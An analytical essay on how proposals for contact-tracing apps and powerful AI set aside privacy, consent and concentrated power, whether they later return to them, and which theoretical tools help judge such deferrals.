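# How proposals for beneficial AI set aside privacy, consent and concentrated power, and whether they return to them

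## What it means to set a constraint aside and to return to it

People who propose a new use of artificial intelligence (AI) or of a large collection of data usually begin with the good it will do. They often postpone questions about privacy, consent and who will control the system. We should ask when postponing these questions is reasonable and whether anyone returns to them.

Singapore's COVID-19 contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, is a small, well-documented case. Residents carried an app or a token that logged nearby devices over Bluetooth so health officials could find people exposed to the virus. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data would be "purely for contact tracing. Period." (Vulcan Post, 2021). In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could demand the same data for criminal investigations. The Ministry of Home Affairs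 (MHA, 2021) told Parliament that the police had sought it once, for a murder committed in May 2020, and got nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

The argument for the programme never addressed whether police access was worth the loss of privacy. Mothership (2021) reported the minister as saying that neither he nor his engineers had thought of police use, which would make the omission an oversight. From here on, bracketing means leaving a constraint out of an argument for the time being, openly or silently, while making the benefit case (the part of a proposal that sets out what good the system will do and how much). People can bracket a constraint without acting in bad faith.

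### Constraints and costs

Calling privacy a constraint is a claim about how it should enter the argument. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea of a constraint its standard form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a state that only protects people's rights to life, liberty, property and contract. Nozick treats those rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good it is.

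Treating privacy as a side constraint differs from weighing it against benefits. Let B(x) be the good that a policy x does and P(x) the privacy it takes away. Someone who weighs the two picks the policy with the highest B(x) − w·P(x), where w is the weight given to privacy. For any finite w, a large enough benefit will outweigh the loss. Someone who treats privacy as a side constraint first rules out every policy that violates it, however much good the policy does, and then picks the one with the highest B(x) from those that remain.

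A side constraint also differs from a goal of minimizing violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a person, A, who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing a bystander, B. If the aim were to minimize murders, A should kill B. On Nozick's view A may not, because B's right limits what A may do regardless of the total number of murders. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2021* (2021) make the same point with a sheriff, who may not violate an innocent person's rights even if doing so would produce more good overall.

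Nozick's argument for this rests on the separateness of persons. A person may sensibly accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person benefits. When one person suffers so that another gains, no larger being benefits overall; somebody has used the first person for the sake of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on well-being, does not have to believe in any larger being. They can start from the principle that less harm is better than more, and treat the single person's choice as the special case in which only one person is affected. Nozick offers material for a reply but, in the encyclopedia's judgement, no compelling case.

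The constraints may also be less firm than the slogan suggests. People can waive them, as a boxer waives the right not to be struck. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether they may be violated to avert "catastrophic moral horror". In one chapter he also supposes that others may cross a person's boundary without consent if they pay due compensation. Lawyers say that such a right is protected by a liability rule, which allows taking with compensation, rather than a property rule, which requires consent first. Nozick conceded that allowing people to cross boundaries and pay compensation still uses others as means, and later in the book he returned to the stricter reading. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) identifies a different main fault, a slide from rights that hold "to some extent" to rights that hold "entirely".

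This report needs only the more moderate position, that a side constraint is a limit that a larger benefit does not *by itself* override. To override it, someone has to show more than the benefit. European privacy law works roughly this way. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in 1950, forbids interference with private life unless it is in accordance with the law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of the public interests it lists.

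### What privacy, consent and dispersed power protect

Privacy protects people's reasonable expectations about who will know what about them. In *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives the example of a family doctor who gives the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that recovering patients can get holiday deals. The disclosure is wrong even though some patients might welcome the offer.

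Consent protects people's say over what happens to them and to anything they hand over. Patients may agree to let clinical researchers use their records, then find that the data, or a model trained on it, helps an insurer score risks or an employer screen applicants. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) treat this reuse as a gap in European law.

Dispersed power protects people's ability to hold those who run a system to account. A company can gain power over many people without exposing any patient's file, for example by building a model from properly anonymised records and then deciding alone which insurers and employers may use it. The PANELFIT guidelines on European data protection law accordingly describe limits on what data may be used for as limits on the power that comes from holding it.

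The constraint on concentrated power fits Nozick's scheme least well. His rights belong to individuals and hold before any state exists, whereas the distribution of power is a feature of institutions, and no one person can waive the constraint on everyone's behalf. It can still limit how people pursue a goal, but the argument for it has to rest on accountability rather than the separateness of persons.

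### Five ways of deferring a constraint

The most candid way to defer a constraint is to declare it out of scope, which tells readers what is missing and where to look for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China in which a tracing authority can, under legal process, identify who is behind an agent. If that authority colludes with a platform, the system no longer protects anonymity. The proposal excludes this case but adds, "We do not pretend the boundary makes the risk disappear."

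Other proposals assume the problem is solved, usually by a technical measure that solves only part of it. Anonymisation is the common example. It may hide who the patients in a dataset were, but Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that it also takes the dataset outside the European Union's data protection regulation, which leaves harmful reuse uncontrolled. Singapore's engineers had likewise encrypted the data on each device, purged it after 25 days and published the code. Those measures protected people against location tracking and casual snooping, but not against a police officer with a lawful order to hand over the phone.

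A proposal can also leave the constraint to a later body, such as a regulator, an ethics board or a legislature. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* does this. It concedes that a tracing power meant for serious crime may spread to civil disputes and routine surveillance. It calls this a governance risk that no protocol can remove, and turns to institutional design to make the spread detectable and reversible. This approach is often sensible, but it works only if the later body exists and has the power to refuse.

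Some measures set a constraint aside on the promise that they will be limited or temporary. Sweden's Terrorist Act of the early 1970s allowed preventive phone tapping, without the usual level of suspicion, against foreigners whom the state wanted to deport but could not. Legislators accepted this only because the group was so small, usually no more than three people a year. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes how the promise held for decades, with an inquiry in the late 1980s calling further exceptions "out of the question". But when the government widened preventive surveillance in 2007, it cited the old act as evidence that the new powers were not unprecedented.

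The remaining way is to redescribe the constraint as an obstacle to the system's benefit. Naarttijärvi quotes a Swedish government bill on police access to communications metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where): "Excessive regulation risks hindering collection in an undesirable way." The resulting 2012 law let law enforcement agencies authorise their own access without a court. Of the five ways, this is probably the hardest to reverse. An author who declares privacy out of scope still thinks of it as something owed, but once it is described as a delay or a compliance burden, removing it looks like an improvement and nobody has a reason to return to it.

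### Purpose limitation and function creep

A constraint changes while it is deferred, because the system keeps running and other people find uses for it. Data protection law addresses this mainly through purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one stated purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), written by the EU's data protection authorities, divides the rule into two parts. Whoever collects the data must specify an explicit and legitimate purpose beforehand, and any further use must be compatible with that purpose.

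A new purpose can be compatible with the original one without being identical to it. The Working Party saw value in some additional uses and asked for each case to be judged on how the old and new purposes relate, what people could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use would affect people, and what safeguards exist. Legislators have also settled some cases in advance. The EU regulation, in the text that the Carter Center reproduces, does not count scientific research as incompatible, provided that safeguards apply. British law now goes much further and lists reuses that organisations may treat as compatible by definition. According to the ICO's guidance of March 2026, these include detecting or investigating crime and protecting public security. If people gave their data by consent, this applies only where it would be unreasonable to ask them again. Even with that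 limit, organisations in Britain can sometimes treat the kind of reuse that caused an uproar in Singapore as compatible with the original purpose.

Critics speak of function creep when a system's use spreads beyond its first purpose. Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that none had analysed it. Koops defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change must be one of kind, and people must fail to recognise it as such. This second condition separates creep from innovation, the name people give to much of the growth they welcome in what a system does. In a preprint of the paper, Koops explains that creep causes concern partly because nobody has acknowledged that the change needs discussion. People who call a change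 function creep are therefore claiming that what looked like another small step was a change of kind, and demanding the debate that was skipped.

In Singapore, police access changed what the data were for, but hardly anyone noticed until January 2021. Parliament debated the change openly the following month. From then on, police use of the data for serious crimes was no longer creep by Koops's definition, but it still went beyond what the minister had promised.

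In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, objects to this framing. He argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so calling function creep an exception credits the people in charge with control they lack. The word "proper" also obscures who had the power to decide what the system was for. His best example involves no change of function. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data analytics firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government, although the programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' data. The possibility of a new use was enough to put the workers at risk. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on the stated purpose alone, but a stated purpose is still needed because without one there would be nothing to hold an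 operator to.

The concept of function creep does not cover some losses. Naarttijärvi distinguishes it from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which a surveillance power keeps its purpose but its protections weaken. After a public backlash in 2008, Sweden kept its police from directing the interception of international cable traffic. In 2013 the government let them direct it, provided they received no intelligence about matters already under criminal investigation, and in 2019 it dropped that condition as impractical. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reports a related change that the concept misses, in which American welfare systems can drift in one direction between supporting claimants and controlling them while their official purpose stays the same.

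### Four degrees of return

A constraint returns when people take it up again after leaving it out. Since an apology and a deletion order are very different events, it helps to grade them:

1. In writing: someone responsible for the system acknowledges the constraint in a statement, report or revised policy.
2. In a binding rule: a law, contract or court order sets the limit, and breaking it has consequences.
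3. In observed practice: there is evidence, ideally from outside the organisation, that those who run the system keep to the limit.
4. In repair: someone undoes what happened in the meantime, for instance by deleting data, asking again for consent, compensating people or reopening decisions.

The scale is this report's own way of comparing cases, not an established measure. A case can reach a higher level without meeting the ones below it. For example, police may stop using a tool that no rule forbids, or a rule may become law without changing practice.

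Singapore reached the first degree within days, when the government admitted its error in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), published by MDDI, the ministry for digital development. The law that followed limited police use to seven categories of serious offence and made other use by officials a crime. This rule is binding but looser than the original promise. On practice, the only evidence given here is the government's own statement. Shanmugam (2022), then home affairs minister, said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* that the police had made no further use of the data. Repair would have to address the many people who had joined on untrue terms, since participation had already reached 78% when Balakrishnan (2021) corrected the record in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*.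 Nozick's two readings of a right lead to different conclusions about whether repair is enough. If a right is only a claim to compensation, paying people or deleting their data could settle the matter, but if it is a claim to be asked first, later repair makes up for the loss and not for the missing choice.

A project can end without a return to the constraint it set aside. A city may switch off its cameras because the budget ran out, while the supplier keeps the recordings, the rules stay the same and the next administration is free to buy the same system again. The constraint has not returned, even if opponents of the cameras count this as a victory. Similarly, Balakrishnan promised to stand TraceTogether down "happily and cheerfully" after the pandemic. That would stop the collection of new data, but the police would keep their general power to demand data from anyone, including whatever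 the next programme collects, unless Parliament decided otherwise. A constraint can also return while a project continues, if the system is put under a limit it once lacked.

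## Theory: when a constraint can be left out of a benefit argument

People often have good reasons for leaving a constraint out of an argument. An epidemiologist who estimates how many infections a contact-tracing app prevents already has to work out how the virus spreads, how well Bluetooth measures distance and how many people obey an alert. If they also had to decide whether the police may read the data, they would answer neither question well. Lawyers and legislators know more about police powers, and they can use the estimate when they decide what the police may do. The estimate misleads no one as long as the epidemiologist states what it leaves out.

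This defence is sound on one condition: the missing factor must not change the value of what the argument keeps.

### Leaving out and assuming away

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (1989), in *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries*, gives the defence a logical basis. She was answering critics who thought theories of justice too abstract to deal with the lives of women or of people in poor countries. She replied that abstracting from a feature only means making no claim that depends on whether the feature is present. Everyone who uses language does this, because no description is complete. Idealisation, by contrast, assumes that people or things have a certain feature, so the reasoning does not apply to those that lack it.

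The claim "If 80% of residents carry this app, it will reach most contacts" leaves out privacy, and what the police do with the data doesn't affect whether it is true. "This app will reach most contacts" depends on people carrying the app. If they will do so only because of a promise about their data, anyone who makes this second claim is assuming that the government will keep the promise.

O'Neill's own example is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which derives principles from what people would choose if they did not know their place in society. Rawls needed these people to care about later generations, so he suggested treating them as heads of families. O'Neill objects that this assumes a just form of family in which one member can speak for the others, and so leaves out the question of justice between men and women. She calls such moves "idealization masquerading as abstraction". Rawls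 did not set out to exclude the question, but he had assumed an answer to it while solving a different problem.

Some philosophers reject the distinction because they think leaving a feature out amounts to denying that it exists. Hope (2016), in *Idealization, Justice, and the Form of Practical Reason*, answers that this contradicts what O'Neill wrote about bracketing. The reply seems right, since a description of people that omits their height does not imply that they have none. Greta Favara, in *Abstraction and Idealization*, accepts the logical distinction but doubts that it helps anyone choose what to leave out. Countless partial descriptions of a thing are true, so we cannot decide which facts to omit just by checking that the description is true. The choice depends on what the description is for. A benefit case is meant to show how much good a system will do and whether it is better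 than the alternatives, so an omission is harmless if it changes neither conclusion.

### When the parts do not add up

Let B(x, c) be the good that a system x does, where c indicates whether its operators keep a given constraint. A benefit argument that leaves out c gives the right figure only if B(x, c) is the same whether they keep the constraint or break it. An argument that only ranks systems needs a weaker condition, that the system that does more good when operators keep the constraint also does more good when they break it. This condition is a form of what philosophers and economists call separability.

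Shelly Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) criticizes arguments that assume this kind of independence. Such arguments are common in ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates the method with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under water and lets him die. The cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, and Smith's behaviour seems no worse than Jones's. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

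Kagan replied that this follows only if each moral factor adds its own amount to a total. Someone could describe another pair of cases, just as well matched, in which the killing seems far worse. The method would then prove both that killing is worse and that it is not. Kagan also asked why the factors should add rather than multiply or combine in some other way.

He was writing about the moral status of acts, not the worth of public programmes. But anyone who first estimates the benefit of a system and later subtracts the loss of privacy relies on a similar assumption. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Campbell Brown, 2020) discusses a clear case, drawn from Kant, where the assumption fails. On Kant's view, it is better that a virtuous person be happy and that a vicious person be unhappy. No single value for happiness fits both judgements, because it would have to be positive for the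 virtuous person and negative for the vicious one.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends additivity in *Is value additive?*, holding that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features. But he starts from things that people value for their own sake, such as freedom from pain. People value a contact-tracing app only because it prevents illness, and how much illness it prevents may depend on everything else the government does.

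Brown's partial defence is more useful here. He argues that the usual counterexamples count overlapping parts twice, and that the sums come out right once the parts are properly separated. His corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y),

where v is the value of a state of affairs. Let X stand for "the government keeps its privacy promise" and Y for "the app runs". The second term is then the value of "if the government keeps its promise, the app runs". The sum works, but the promise now sits inside the term for the benefit, so nobody can calculate that term with privacy left out.

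Brown also argues that in practice only the values of complete things matter, meaning things that can exist on their own. Nothing can be red without being a particular shade of red. Similarly, any app a government launches must have some arrangement for who may see the data, even if nobody thought about it.

### An app that needs two people

The dependence is easy to calculate for contact-tracing apps, because an app detects a contact only if both people have it. If a share *a* of the population has the app, and those people mix with everyone else at random, the chance that both people in a meeting have it is *a* × *a*. The app covers 64% of pairs at 80% adoption and 36% at 60% adoption, so reducing adoption by a quarter reduces coverage by 44%.

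Now suppose, as a hypothetical example, that adoption falls because the government broke a promise to use the data only for tracing. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* gives a fuller formula, in which the share of risky contacts an app detects is

true positive rate × *a*² × tracing coverage.

The true positive rate is the share of risky contacts that the app recognises as risky when both people carry it. The study estimated tracing coverage from the share of users who said they followed quarantine rules. For England's app, it used a true positive rate of 69%, tracing coverage of 80% and adoption of 28%, and found that the app detected about 4.3% of real contacts. With England's other figures and our hypothetical adoption rates, the app would detect 35% of contacts if the government kept its promise and 20% if the government broke it.

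Suppose also that the health ministry could spend the same money on human tracers who would find 25%. It should choose the app if it will keep the promise, and the tracers otherwise. Leaving the promise out of the comparison therefore overstates the benefit and can also lead the ministry to choose the wrong option.

Lower adoption can reduce the benefit by less than these numbers suggest. If people who carry the app mostly meet each other, coverage falls less steeply than the square of adoption. False alerts also fall in the same proportion as true ones, which offsets part of the loss. An app can be useful even without very high adoption. *A population-based controlled experiment assessing the epidemiological impact of digital contact tracing* traces the widely repeated 60% target to a misreading of an earlier article, and cites studies in which adoption above 20% already has an effect. These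 details change how the benefit varies with adoption, but the benefit still depends on adoption, which in our example depends on the promise.

Modellers may still treat adoption as given. *Impact of Digital Contact Tracing and Other Nonpharmaceutical Interventions on Pandemic Control* holds adoption constant throughout each simulation, which is a reasonable way to find out what a given level achieves. A minister who quotes the result as what the app *will* achieve has turned O'Neill's abstraction into an idealisation. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* presents its results in a safer form by plotting the epidemic's growth rate against uptake. Readers can see how a loss of users would change the growth rate, including whether a shrinking epidemic would start to grow.

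A more serious limit of the example is that it makes privacy matter only because broken promises drive users away. If the police read the data in secret, nobody leaves and the app still covers 64% of pairs. An argument based on adoption alone would then support keeping the breach secret. Someone who regards privacy as a side constraint in Nozick's sense objects to the secret breach regardless of its effect on adoption.

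### The second best

A proposal may also list everything a good system needs, say that it cannot yet guarantee privacy, and recommend delivering the rest. Similar advice in economics turned out to be wrong in general. The conditions for an efficient economy include prices equal to the cost of producing one more unit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom was that governments should bring about these conditions wherever they could, regardless of whether they held elsewhere. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of the conditions from holding, it may no longer be desirable to meet the others.

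David Wiens (2015), in *Assessing Ideal Theories*, explains the theorem with an economy of apples, bananas and coconuts. Apples cost $3 a pound to produce and bananas $1, and both sell at cost. A monopolist sells coconuts for $3, although they cost $1.50 to produce. Consumers therefore treat a coconut as worth a pound of apples, while growers could produce two coconuts for the cost of that pound, so people end up with too few coconuts. Leaving apples and bananas at cost keeps the choice between those two efficient, but cheap apples also draw buyers away from coconuts. A tax on apples might bring some of those buyers back, but it would distort the choice between apples and bananas. Which effect is larger depends on the case, so nobody can tell in advance whether meeting more of the conditions will make people better off.

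The same reasoning applies to data systems. The ideal contact-tracing system might have four features: only health officials see the data, everyone takes part, the records go back a long way, and a central database matches them quickly. If the police can get in, universal participation exposes everyone, long records expose more of each person's life, and the central database gives the police a single place to look. The best system may then be one that keeps short records on people's phones, even though it finds fewer contacts. A designer who sets privacy aside and perfects the other three features could be moving away from that system.

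Readers often take the theorem to prove more than it does. Wiens points out that it applies when one of the principles that make up an ideal is not met, not merely when a background assumption of the theory is false. Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2020) extends it from policies to abstract moral principles. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the result does not hold if the relevant values, and the limits on combining them, are separable. He also thinks that when we describe outcomes in terms of things good in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable outcome may well be the one closest to the ideal.

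On Wiens's reading, the theorem counts against the ideal as a target for reform only if we have good reason to expect that the missing principle will stay unmet. A designer who builds the other three features now is therefore betting that the privacy rule will be added before those features do much damage. We can't judge from theory whether that is a good bet, so it matters whether past proposals returned to the constraints they set aside.

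### How a bar becomes a cost

Even when the benefit is independent of the constraint, the order of the argument can change the decision. Suppose a health ministry has three options. A central database would produce 100 units of good but break a privacy rule. A design that keeps the data on people's phones would produce 85 and comply with the rule. Doing nothing would produce none. If the ministry applies the rule first, it eliminates the central database and picks the phone design. It makes the same choice if it applies the rule last, provided it is still considering all three options.

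The phone design is often no longer an option by the time the rule comes up again. Someone making a benefit case drops it at the start because it scores 85 and the central database scores 100. The engineers then plan the database, and the ministry has to choose between that and nothing. The ministry now appears to lose 100 units by keeping the rule, although it would have lost only 15 at the start. Few ministers would give up that much, so the discussion moves to how much privacy is worth. The rule began as a side constraint, which bars certain designs, but is now treated as an item to subtract from 100.

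Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on doing and allowing harm, explained what people lose in this conversion. He imagined a person trapped on a road, under a morality that lets others destroy his body whenever they would gain more than he would lose. "But then surely he has no real say at all," Quinn wrote. If the others spare him, it is because they would gain too little, not because he has authority over his own body. A patient is in a similar position if their refusal to share medical records counts only when the research is worth less than the refusal.

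The encyclopedia entry treats this as an odd defence of the rights Quinn had in mind, which are rights against being harmed. It shows that people need some area in which their wishes take precedence, but not which area. By the same reasoning, we could give precedence to rights over the upper half of the body. The objection is fair, and it applies to privacy too. Quinn's argument gives us a reason to have some bars, but we need a further argument to make privacy one of them. Someone who regards privacy only as a weighty interest can accept putting a figure on it, but should still insist that the figure is 15 and not 100.

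### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The closest parallel in economics is a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks developed in 1939. Under the older Pareto standard, a change is an improvement only if somebody gains and nobody loses, which rules out nearly every real policy. The Kaldor-Hicks test requires only that the winners *could* fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846. The repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread, and it could pass the test without the buyers paying the landowners anything.

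Suppose a hospital database brings patients gains worth $100 million and costs the people whose records it exposes $30 million. It passes the test because the patients could compensate those people in full and still be $70 million better off. It passes even if the patients never pay and the others bear the loss. A proposal works in the same way if it counts a system's benefit because the system's makers *could* add consent or independent oversight later, since they may never do so.

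Economists had a good reason for the split. They wanted to assess whether a policy increased total wealth and leave to politics the question of who should have it. They set the second question aside openly, which misleads no one who remembers that it is still unanswered. Some defenders also argue that a long series of policies that increase total wealth will benefit everyone, even if each policy hurts someone. That depends on who is hurt each time, because the losses add up if they keep falling on the same people.

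Deferring a constraint can be worse than deferring compensation, partly because a late payment cannot restore a missed choice. It can also leave the party that owes the compensation best placed to refuse it, as when a company gains control of a system that hospitals, employers and the state all need. Bread buyers gained no such power over landowners when the price of grain fell.

### What happens while the constraint waits

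David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 governments could still have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time these problems were obvious, it was hard to do much about them. Collingridge's explanation was that technologies come to depend on one another as they develop, so changing one means changing many others.

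A deferred constraint can fail a cost-benefit test it would have passed earlier. Suppose that keeping data out of police hands prevents harm worth 50. Building the restriction in before launch costs 20. Adding it after launch costs 80, because contractors have to rewrite software, officials have to renegotiate contracts, and other agencies have come to rely on the data. A government that weighs costs and benefits would accept the restriction before launch and reject it afterwards. Its reasoning is sound both times and the harm prevented is the same, so the delay alone changes the result.

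The sunk-cost fallacy often adds to the real costs of switching. Money already spent should not count, because it is gone whatever people choose next, but officials who have spent $10 million on a system are reluctant to tell voters that they will switch it off. Dependence also means that some people and organizations would lose from going back, such as a supplier with a contract to renew, a detective with a useful new source, or a hospital that has closed its old records office. If the system has spread to new uses, through function creep, even more of them would lose.

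Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that this remedy requires knowledge Collingridge said nobody can have early on. Keeping a decision easy to correct costs money, and to decide how much to spend, developers need some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be. Croy thinks such knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

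Collingridge's dilemma is strongest when the harm is unknown, but many of the constraints that proposals set aside, including privacy, concern well-known harms. Singapore's minister may not have thought of police use, but people could have predicted that detectives would want a record of who met whom.

### When urgency is a good reason to wait

Supporters of an early launch can reasonably reply that legislators who write rules before anyone has used a system may forbid the wrong things, and that those rules may be as hard to remove as the technology. Waiting also delays the benefit. If an app would save 50 lives a week, delaying it six weeks for a privacy review would lead to 300 deaths, and the people who die have interests too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his model of when to launch advanced AI partly on the harm done by waiting. Croy argues more modestly that when time is short,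 a less flexible approach can be at least as reasonable as a more flexible one. His examples include the search for an AIDS cure.

The figure of 300 lives is right only if the alternative to launching now is to launch nothing for six weeks. Suppose engineers could release the version that keeps data on phones after one week, and it would save 45 lives a week. Insisting on that version would then mean 50 more deaths in the first week and five more in each week after that, or 75 over the six weeks. That is still a large loss, and some people would say too large, but it is a quarter of the loss in the original argument. Judges who apply the proportionality test similarly ask whether a less intrusive measure would have served the same aim.

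The reply succeeds when the benefit shrinks quickly with time, the harm is uncertain, and the constraint is easy to restore after launch. For example, a government might release an app in the first weeks of an epidemic, while experts still disagree about whether to keep contact records for 14 days or 25. Nobody can settle that without experience of the disease. If the records stay on people's phones, officials can change the number in an update and a wrong first guess does limited damage, so it would be a mistake to hold back the app over this question.

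The case for leaving out a constraint is much weaker for police access. The harm was foreseeable, and a rule against police access could be written without data about the virus. Singapore's Parliament could have debated a legal limit while the engineers were still building the app. A later rule could not fully undo the harm, because detectives would still know what they had read.

The reply is weakest when the deferred question is who will control the system. A regulator that waits may learn more about how an app works or which records the app needs. But if one company or agency becomes harder to refuse each month the system runs, the regulator is also losing the ability to act on what it learns.

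## Written proposals: what AI essays, models and national plans defer

Readers of a published proposal can check which constraints the author set aside, how, and whether the author returned to them later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a good author to check because he wrote three long essays about the same technology in under two years.

### Amodei's world where everything goes right

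Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what powerful AI could do "if everything goes right". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, ending most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease. He explains that he focuses on benefits because he usually talks about risks and people also need something to hope for. The essay is open about deferring the risks, so a careful reader would not take it for a full assessment.

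The bracketing is harder to follow where Amodei explains what could slow this progress. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some problems, physical laws, and "constraints from humans". On the last, he writes that many things can't be done without breaking the law, hurting others or damaging society. He adds that an AI with the right values would not want to do these things, and that if the AI has the wrong values, we are back to discussing risks. These are side constraints, and he assumes the AI's makers have already made it respect them.

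In the same paragraph he moves on to the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's reluctance to change their habits, and the regulations and "misplaced fears" that held back nuclear power. He treats these constraints as obstacles to the benefit and expects intelligence to find ways around them over time, for instance by helping to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He says this should happen "within ethical limits" but does not specify them there.

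Amodei reasonably objects to slow paperwork. Regulators took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, and he thinks two might have been enough. But the rules for clinical trials also require doctors to get patients' consent. If consent and slow paperwork both count as "constraints from humans", readers can't tell which the AI is supposed to get around.

Amodei treats privacy as something autocrats threaten through better surveillance, but not as something people would give up to get AI's benefits. In his section on mental health, he looks forward to an "AI coach" that studies a person's interactions and helps them become more effective. The coach would need a record of that person's conversations, including what was said by friends and colleagues who had not agreed to take part.

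The essay comes closest to discussing consent in a passage on what Amodei calls the opt-out problem. He worries that people who refuse AI's benefits will fall further behind. He rejects coercion and hopes that a better understanding of science will change their minds. People therefore remain free to refuse a drug or an app, although Amodei treats refusal mainly as a mistake to correct. That freedom doesn't help people who object to companies training AI on their data, or to anyone developing powerful AI at all, because nobody gives them the chance to refuse.

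Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead. The coalition would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries, build military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that support it. The plan thus responds to the danger of autocrats concentrating power by concentrating it in democracies. It requires close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, but Amodei suggests little to restrain that partnership beyond the idea that AI could help monitor courts and police for rights violations.

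### What came back in 2026

Fifteen months later, Amodei took up the risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He ranks the groups that might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to put AI companies on the list.

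His changed view of democracies is the clearest example in the three essays of returning to a concern set aside earlier. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, but he now compares them to an immune system that may turn on the body it protects. Governments have so far needed many people to carry out repression, some of whom refuse, but with AI a handful of people might be enough.

Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines", and he doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent them. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, but the government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating it. Until recently nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but an AI could transcribe them all and infer the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. To prevent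 this, Amodei would support new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

Amodei also presents something like the AI coach as a threat. He worries about a personal agent that gets to know someone over years and uses that knowledge to shape all their opinions. He also imagines people who let an AI watch their every move and tell them what to do. These systems would need much the same information as the coach. They differ from it mainly in whose purposes they serve, which users may find hard to judge.

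In a section of the January essay on economic power, Amodei also argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for most people's work, so it may fail if AI removes that need and a few very rich people come to control policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP in his day, a share that would now be about $600 billion. Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. Amodei proposes progressive taxation, philanthropy, and companies that engage with policy without aligning politically with the government. All of these except taxation depend on the goodwill of the people who hold the power.

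In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed laws to address some of these worries. American agencies can now buy data that people have shared with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. He would close this "data broker loophole". He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, for both the police and the army. Where such weapons remain legal, he wants them to be subject to courts, legislation and senior officers, perhaps through an off switch that judges control. Anyone facing adverse action by the government would have a right to advice from AI at least as capable as any the government uses against them.

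Amodei also explains why he did not ask for binding safety rules earlier. Citing Collingridge's dilemma, he says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so early legislation could easily have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests, and planned to use what everyone learned to design stricter rules. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models. If we accept his account, this was a sound deferral, because he gave a reason for waiting and came back to the question when that reason no longer applied.

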